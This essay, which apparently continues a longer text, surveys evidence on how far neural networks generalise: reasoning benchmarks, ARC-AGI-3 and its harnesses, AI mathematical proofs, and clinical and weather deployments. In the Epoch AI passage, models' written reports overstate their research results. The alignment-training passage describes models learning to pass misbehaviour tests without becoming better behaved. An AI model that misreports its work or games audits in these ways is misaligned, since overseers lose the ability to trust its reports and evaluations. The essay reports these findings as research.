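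Accuracy fell much more when the Apple team added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted five. GPT-4o's accuracy was 94.9% on the ordinary templates and 63.1% on problems with such a remark. The figures were 92.7% and 77.4% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering).

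Chance cannot explain drops of that size. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model can learn the shortcut of using all of them, much as Pomerleau's network learned to rely on roadside grass. A kiln operator's description of a fault would contain many irrelevant details, and a model that tried to use them all would handle it badly.

### Longer puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers instead used puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

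The team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did about as well or better on the shortest puzzles, but the reasoning models did clearly better on medium ones. Both scored zero beyond a certain length. As the puzzles approached that length, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had room to write more. Including the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

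Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test's design had caused some of the models' failures. The models had to write out every move, and a 15-disk puzzle needs 32,767 moves. At ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per move, the answer would be several times longer than the models' limit of about 64,000 tokens. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, because under their rules a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs of people across. The Apple team had counted the models' failure to solve these puzzles as errors. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models did well. He later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

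*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove both flaws. A reasoning model could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when it was given only solvable ones. But models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them solve it in stages. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, which fits easily within the output limit, so part of the original finding still holds.

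Accumulated errors may explain why models fail on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. By the formula that Dziri and colleagues used for multiplication, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake will finish eight disks about 77% of the time, ten disks about 36% of the time and 20 disks almost never. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) completed a 20-disk puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system asked a small language model for one move at a time, had several copies vote on each move, and discarded replies that showed signs of confusion. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. However, people had split the puzzle into single moves and put the strategy in the prompt, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can work out a strategy for a problem it has never met.

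### Games with unexplained rules

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, designs tests that people find easy and AI systems find hard. In March 2026 it launched ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games described in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The game changes only when the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win.

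The designers tried to require only knowledge that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist and collide, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The score depends on how many actions a model takes. For each completed level it is

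S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, a model that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%, while a model that finishes all five with twice as many actions scores only 25%. A low score can therefore mean slow play as well as failure. Reasoning costs nothing, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, because only actions in the game count.

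Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. It describes these games as 100% solvable by humans, which does not mean that everyone can solve them. The baseline for each level is roughly the middle action count among the people who completed that level.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder and are designed to have little in common with the public ones. At launch, the best frontier model scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for September, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) covers those the foundation released on 4 December.

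| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's own set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize found that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and used its own shorthand to record the state of the board and plan moves. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

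These results are strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat patterns from their training. In nine months, the best score without an adapter rose from 0.5% to 81.2% on games whose rules the models had to discover by playing.

### What the harnesses add

The difference between the last two columns comes from the harness, the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% had puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory.

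凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) reports that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past actions and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest messages.

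OpenAI changed two settings. One keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other, called compaction, condenses a long history so that the model does not lose the early part. In OpenAI's tests, these changes raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model wrote to a sixth. The starting score was higher than the official 7.8%, probably because OpenAI used the public games, which are easier.

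ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI's settings did. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none".

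Constantin is right that the widely quoted comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% is unfair, since Sol did not have the adapter. The fair comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. But the headline gives the harness too much credit. When Sol had similar help with its memory, it reached only 38.3%, so most of Astra's lead must come from the model. Claude Fable 5.2 later reached 81.2% without an adapter.

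### Whether a harness counts as engineering for the task

When the foundation launched the benchmark, it said that its official leaderboard would not use a harness, because a truly general system should not need "task-specific external handholding". For the general-purpose claim, it matters that the provider adapter is not task-specific engineering. The adapter contains no information about the games, and a company could use the same settings for a long job in accounting or software. Its main drawback is that each provider has its own version, which makes it harder to compare models fairly.

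Some other harnesses do contain help with the task. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other public games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. Strategies people had devised for familiar games worked on similar games but failed on different ones, as the training methods in the SCAN experiments did.

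NVIDIA (2026) adapted AVO, an agent system that had previously written faster code for graphics chips, to play the games in ARC-AGI-3. The engineers kept the agent but changed its tools and how it received feedback. With this system, Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels, raising its score from about 30% to 100%. This suggests that one agent design can work in two very different fields, with some work to adapt it to each. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar games, because NVIDIA used the public set. The ARC Prize Foundation warns against relying on public scores, and has released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves.

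What the early models lacked is also disputed. The foundation took the Duke result as proof that models could read the screens well enough and that their reasoning was at fault. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that the scores depend on perception rather than planning. If so, a harness that makes the grid easier for the model to interpret may raise scores more than one that helps it plan. This would matter to a factory because changing how a model receives its readings is usually cheaper than changing the model.

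The foundation expects the most general ideas in harnesses to become part of the models or the services companies sell around them. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique outside researchers applied to language models, and developers later trained models to do it. The same seems to be happening with memory.

### A competition for purpose-built systems

ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark, tests the same kind of ability without interaction. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average.

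The foundation runs an annual competition on hidden puzzles, with strict limits on computing power. A team from NVIDIA won in 2025 with 24.03%. They had trained a fairly small language model on artificial puzzles, then trained it further during the test on the examples in each new puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost at $0.20 per puzzle. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and Faisal reports that three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the main prize. The winning system on the competition version of ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%.

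ARC Prize describes competition entries as "purpose-built" methods, so these scores do not support the claim that a single model can learn any task. They do show that people can quickly build a good system for a narrow kind of problem once they know what it looks like. One 76-million-parameter network, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score on the private puzzles.

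Explicit rules also helped, at least for a while. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest set of rules to explain each puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVIDIA's 2025 system, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The program relied on pattern detectors that its designers wrote using ideas about what people know from an early age. This was evidence that built-in knowledge can add something to a network, although Chen later scored far higher than 31.53%.

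### Secret training data

Outsiders cannot inspect a frontier model's training data, so they cannot be sure that a game or puzzle was new to it. The earlier ARC tests show how hard it is to keep a test unfamiliar. Their final scores came from private puzzles, which should have ruled out simple memorisation. But a developer can ask a model to invent and attempt similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions that a program confirms. After millions of rounds, the private puzzles may closely resemble something in the training data even if none has leaked.

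The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its staff gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that its training data included a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material contributed to its score.

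ARC-AGI-3's designers responded by making the private games differ from the public ones. Under their test, two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, that things with a common pattern can be described more briefly together than separately.

Such a test can compare games with one another, but not with a company's training data. OpenAI's models scored 0.43% in May and 62.7% in September. The rise could have come from better general reasoning or from training on thousands of invented games, and the published scores fit either explanation. Training on invented games is less likely to explain the whole rise, because the private games have unfamiliar mechanics. Even if that training helped, the models had learned something that carried over to new rules, much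 as Lake and Baroni's network learned to combine new words after practising on many invented languages.

How a model learned doesn't matter to someone who just wants it to play puzzle games, but it does matter to a brickworks, because nobody is likely to have trained a model on thousands of simulated kilns.

### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem avoids part of this difficulty, because the training data cannot contain its solution. The strongest evidence of this kind comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification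 of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Other major results followed within two weeks:

- Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the famous P ≠ NP problem, as Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.
- OpenAI released an efficient algorithm for linear programming of a kind that researchers had sought for decades, along with a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls these the two big open problems in optimisation.
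- An internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem by building a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.
- An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central problem in topology.

The models could not have produced these results by copying. They must have combined known ideas in ways that no mathematician had managed, which is a much harder form of recombination than following "jump twice" in SCAN. Anyone who makes a general argument that neural networks cannot go beyond their training data now has to explain these results.

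These results are less informative about how often a model succeeds on a new problem, because the companies announced their successes and outsiders do not know how many other problems the models attempted. Specialists also helped with some of the work. Alpöge has described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians had also spent generations stating these problems precisely and developing the theory around them, and the models had trained on much of that work.

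### A research problem that models did not solve

Machine-learning research seems well suited to language models, since the web is full of papers and code on the subject. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. The first two models had not seen the human method. They ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments during the tests.

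GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gave, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' written accounts overstated what they had found, so a manager who read only those accounts would have thought the projects had gone better than they had.

Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but still did not fully solve the task. Both already knew about the human method, so their results do not measure how well they would have done on a new problem. A test of this kind can go out of date within months, as soon as developers train a model on text that describes the answer.

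The comparison with mathematics is loose, because this is one research task and the November proofs came from newer or internal models. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, found only a small part of an improvement that human researchers had already shown to be possible.

### Why checkable answers may matter

One explanation for the difference is that a computer can check a proof. During training, a model can therefore attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the attempts that a program marks as correct, without anyone reading them. After training, a system can make many attempts and keep one that passes the check, as in protein design.

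Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts and the attempts are independent. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A reliable checker can then pick out any valid proofs. Without a checker, the user has 500 attempted proofs, of which about five are valid, and no easy way to tell which. o3 benefited from testing its own programs at the informatics olympiad for the same reason.

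The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers enough knowledge of it and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Marcus likewise expected Astra to do best where a computer can verify the answers, and to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

Epoch AI's result suggests that the difficulty of checking a solution also matters. A new training method can be tested by training a network with it and measuring the outcome. But each test takes time and money, the measurements are noisy, and a method that helps a small network may not help a large one. Lean, by contrast, can determine definitively whether each step of a proof is valid.

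This explanation fits the pattern well, but nobody has isolated the effect of checking, which is hard to separate from the effect of investment. AI companies have also put a lot of money and talent into mathematics and programming, partly because answers in those fields can be checked. If the explanation is right, a brickworks should expect better results from a model that forecasts output than from one that recommends how to rebuild the kiln, because the factory can compare the forecast with the real figure an hour later.

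### Best performance and consistency

A proof has to be right only once, and then anyone can reuse it, but in most practical work a model must give acceptable answers every day. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this difference in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong.

On a single try, the best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then asked the questions repeatedly and in slightly different forms, and gave credit only if a model was consistently right. The average for the top five fell to 86%. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model at its best and hide how poorly it can perform.

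The fall to 86% means that many of the errors occur on only some tries when a question is repeated or reworded. If the model always failed on the same 3% of questions and always got the rest right, its consistency score would be 97%, the same as for a single try. Inconsistent errors are hard to guard against, because one good answer doesn't show that the model will get the question right again.

Small error rates also add up with use. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 24 hourly forecasts right on fewer than half of days (0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48). Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious an error would be and whether anyone would notice it.

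These results are clearly better than those in *GSM-Symbolic*. In 2024, GPT-4o lost about a third of its accuracy when a problem contained an irrelevant remark, whereas the leading models of 2026 stay right on most questions through several changes. The two tests use different questions, so the figures do not measure the improvement exactly. Mistakes in perceiving images accounted for 73% of wrong answers in the newer test. Longer reasoning helped much less with these than with mistakes about text, presumably because a model that has misread a picture then reasons from the wrong facts. A model's mathematics scores are therefore not a reliable guide to how well it would inspect photographs of bricks for a factory.

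### Whether trained conduct carries over

Developers also train models in how to behave, for example to be honest and avoid causing harm, which researchers call alignment training. Like any other training, it must generalise, because nobody can include every situation in which a model will be used. Its results are also harder to test than mathematical answers, because no program can check whether an action was right.

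Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several kinds of alignment training in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models. Their main test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it might misbehave. Training the model on similar dilemmas improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits, so it had apparently learned to handle that type of scenario without becoming better behaved in general.

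Less direct training generalised more widely. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behaved well.

One possible reason is that a model can pass a narrow set of cases by learning which response fits each kind of scene, whereas advice and explanations cover many situations and include the reasons for acting. Varied training also helped networks on SCAN, but language models are much more complicated than those networks, so the similarity is only suggestive.

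Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging assessment. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but Lindsey works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic and has unusually close access to the models.

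The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some training methods carry over to certain new situations, while Lindsey was judging what such efforts often achieve. If a company uses a model as an agent, the model's good behaviour in a demonstration is therefore limited evidence of how it will behave with different tools or under a different kind of pressure. An audit is more informative if it uses situations that differ from those in the training, but only the developer knows what the training included.

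## What happened when learned systems were put to use

Researchers choose the cases in benchmarks and audits. When a hospital, weather service or taxi company uses a system, the system has to handle whatever cases arise, and the outcome also depends on the staff, equipment and routines around it. Records of such use are the most relevant evidence for a buyer, but they are harder to interpret than an experiment because several things usually change at once.

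### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection that can make organs fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose records software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic built the model from a large dataset of about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

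Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. The chest X-ray scores use the same scale. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospitals and got an AUC of 0.63.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
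|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 2,552 cases, it flagged only 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time, so it added little to what doctors already knew.

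The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the tool's shortfall in accuracy to two decisions about what the model should predict. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing practices vary. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients.

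The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well partly through a shortcut, by detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. A later study supports this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

The first version of Epic's model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and the second uses boosted trees, so neither is a neural network. The case is still good evidence against the claim that neural networks can learn any task without a domain expert, because a network trained on the same labels would have had the same problem. More records with those labels would not have solved it, because the solution required knowing how hospitals bill and when doctors order antibiotics.

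The first model's performance also depended heavily on the hospital. Outside tests gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

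Epic released a revised model in 2022 that addressed these problems and let each hospital adjust it using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The last two columns of the table apply if each hospital sets its alarm to catch 60% of cases.

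| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers the alarm | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The revised model beat the original at every site, and Epic's own AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 were close to the outside results this time. But the right setting differed so much between sites that Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's. A high AUC also did not guarantee useful alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. Staff at the four health systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every case that developed within 12 hours.

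These results may slightly overstate the model's performance. The study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert could have prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect unlikely. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

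### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness unless doctors catch the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and a result could take ten weeks. Google's neural network could return a result in under ten minutes and had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests.

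For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that used the network. Its developers had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality to avoid diagnosing from poor images. But nurses often had to take pictures in poor light and screen dozens of patients an hour. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the network rejected more than a fifth of the images.

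Each rejection meant the patient had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system had to upload every picture. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

The problems came from the lighting, the connection and the rule for rejected images, none of which the network's accuracy score measured. They don't show that the network misread the images it accepted. The team dealt with part of the problem by changing the rule so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patients' records, and only patients who needed a referral had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

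In a larger study in Thailand, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine clinics. The network caught 91.4% of cases that threatened a patient's sight, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image as a precaution. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

The same system has since screened more than 600,000 people in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, compared its readings of 4,537 randomly sampled images with those of US ophthalmologists. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases and classed the rest as moderate, so the clinics referred every severe case. Several of the researchers worked for Google, and the sample left out images the ophthalmologists could not agree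 on, which probably made the task easier.

The system still refused 20.9% of the images. The ophthalmologists found only 13.1% unreadable, so they could read at least 351 of the 947 that it refused. The system rejected about a third of images from patients over 60, but only 15% of those from younger patients. The 97.0% covers only readable images, so a clinic with many elderly patients would need to plan for the rest.

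### A randomised trial in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one supported by AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies the software as a convolutional network called Transpara. It gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

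*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result, on interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
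| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if its rate of interval cancers was clearly less than 20% above the old procedure's. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The new procedure therefore passed, but the reduction could be due to chance. The improvement in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

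This trial provides stronger evidence than the sepsis and retinopathy studies because random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the two groups of women explain the result. The trial also tested the software together with the routine around it. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports using a network alongside specialists but provides little evidence about using one without them.

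### Weather forecasts learned from past weather

Physics-based forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and use equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes. They repeat this until they reach the forecast date, which requires a supercomputer. A learned model replaces the equations with a network. Most of these networks train on ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather by ECMWF, the European forecasting centre. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts its state some hours later, and the training program compares this prediction with ERA5. For longer forecasts, the network uses its own prediction as the next input, so a 15-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 60 steps.

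Nobody writes the laws of physics into such a network, which is good evidence for the one-method version of the claim. But the data still depends on physics, because ECMWF uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations from weather stations and satellites.

Early learned models gave a single forecast and aimed for the smallest average error, which tends to weaken storms. Suppose a hurricane will bring winds of 50 metres per second to one of two towns and 10 to the other, with equal chances. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 30 for both, which neither town will experience. Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts. Developers can train them with the continuous ranked probability score:

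CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

Here *y* is the actual outcome, and *x* and *x′* are two independent random picks from the ensemble. Lower scores are better. If the true wind speed is 50 and an ensemble's two forecasts are both 44, the score is 6. Forecasts of 40 and 48 have the same average but score 6 − 2 = 4, because the second term lowers the score when the forecasts cover a range of possibilities.

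The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) compares it with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. The official forecasts are hard to beat because specialists make them after consulting many models, but part of one season is a small sample.

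In a larger comparison, a learned model again forecast storms' paths better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, a Google DeepMind ensemble model, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones around the world in 2025. FGN forecast location more accurately for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. It also located the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

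FGN tended to underestimate cyclones' highest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference data on average. This may be partly because FGN was trained on ERA5, which also underestimates those winds. FGN's developers trained it further on ECMWF's more recent operational data, but this did not remove the bias. The good results on strength in 2026 do not necessarily contradict this finding, because Google DeepMind said when it launched its cyclone system in 2025 that it had also trained the system on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, including their measured strength.

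### Storms beyond the training data

Forecasters need to know whether a learned model can predict a storm stronger than any in its training data. Meteorologists use the term "grey swan" for an extreme event that is plausible but has not yet occurred. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem. They trained copies of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One copy had all the data, and another had the data without any tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest classes. They tested the copies on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

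The copy trained without strong storms could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. It did about as well as the full version on ordinary global weather, so the usual test scores would not have revealed the problem. The researchers also trained copies with strong storms removed from only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These copies showed some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that region, so they had apparently learned from strong storms elsewhere.

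Learned weather models show a similar weakness on real records. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several learned models with ECMWF's main physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths. For heat records, the learned models predicted temperatures that were too low, and the error grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

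These failures are compatible with learned models' success in the 2026 hurricane season, because most hurricanes resemble earlier ones and the average error mostly reflects those storms. Suppose a learned model misses by 100 km on 95 ordinary storms and by 300 km on five unusual ones, while a physics-based model misses by 130 km on the ordinary storms and 200 km on the unusual ones. The learned model has the lower average error, 110 km compared with 133.5 km, but it is less accurate on the five unusual storms.

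Large-scale winds steer a hurricane along its path, and decades of data contain many examples of them. Its strength is measured by its highest winds, which occur in a small area near the centre and may reach values that are rare in the data. Some paths are unusual too. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an early learned model, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but was worse at predicting rare sudden turns.

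Models in use have also trained on the strong storms that Sun and colleagues removed, so a new category 5 hurricane usually differs less from their training data than it did from the experimental copy's. A storm that sets a local record may also resemble earlier storms elsewhere. In April 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as any storm there in the training data of GraphCast, another learned model, but GraphCast still forecast the storm eight days ahead. In a later paper, Sun and colleagues attributed this to similar storms in other regions and found no sign that the model had extrapolated from weaker storms.

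The study of record-breaking events mainly covers models that give a single forecast, and newer ensembles may do better. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN's advantage over the physics-based ensemble was larger near cyclones than across the globe. But they did not separate out storms more extreme than any in the training data, so they did not answer Sun and colleagues' question.

One possible remedy is to create artificial extremes. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly changed the recorded starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their weather model, the altered storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other uses. The artificial storms can only be as realistic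 as the model that produces them, so specialists would still need to check them.

### Robotaxis

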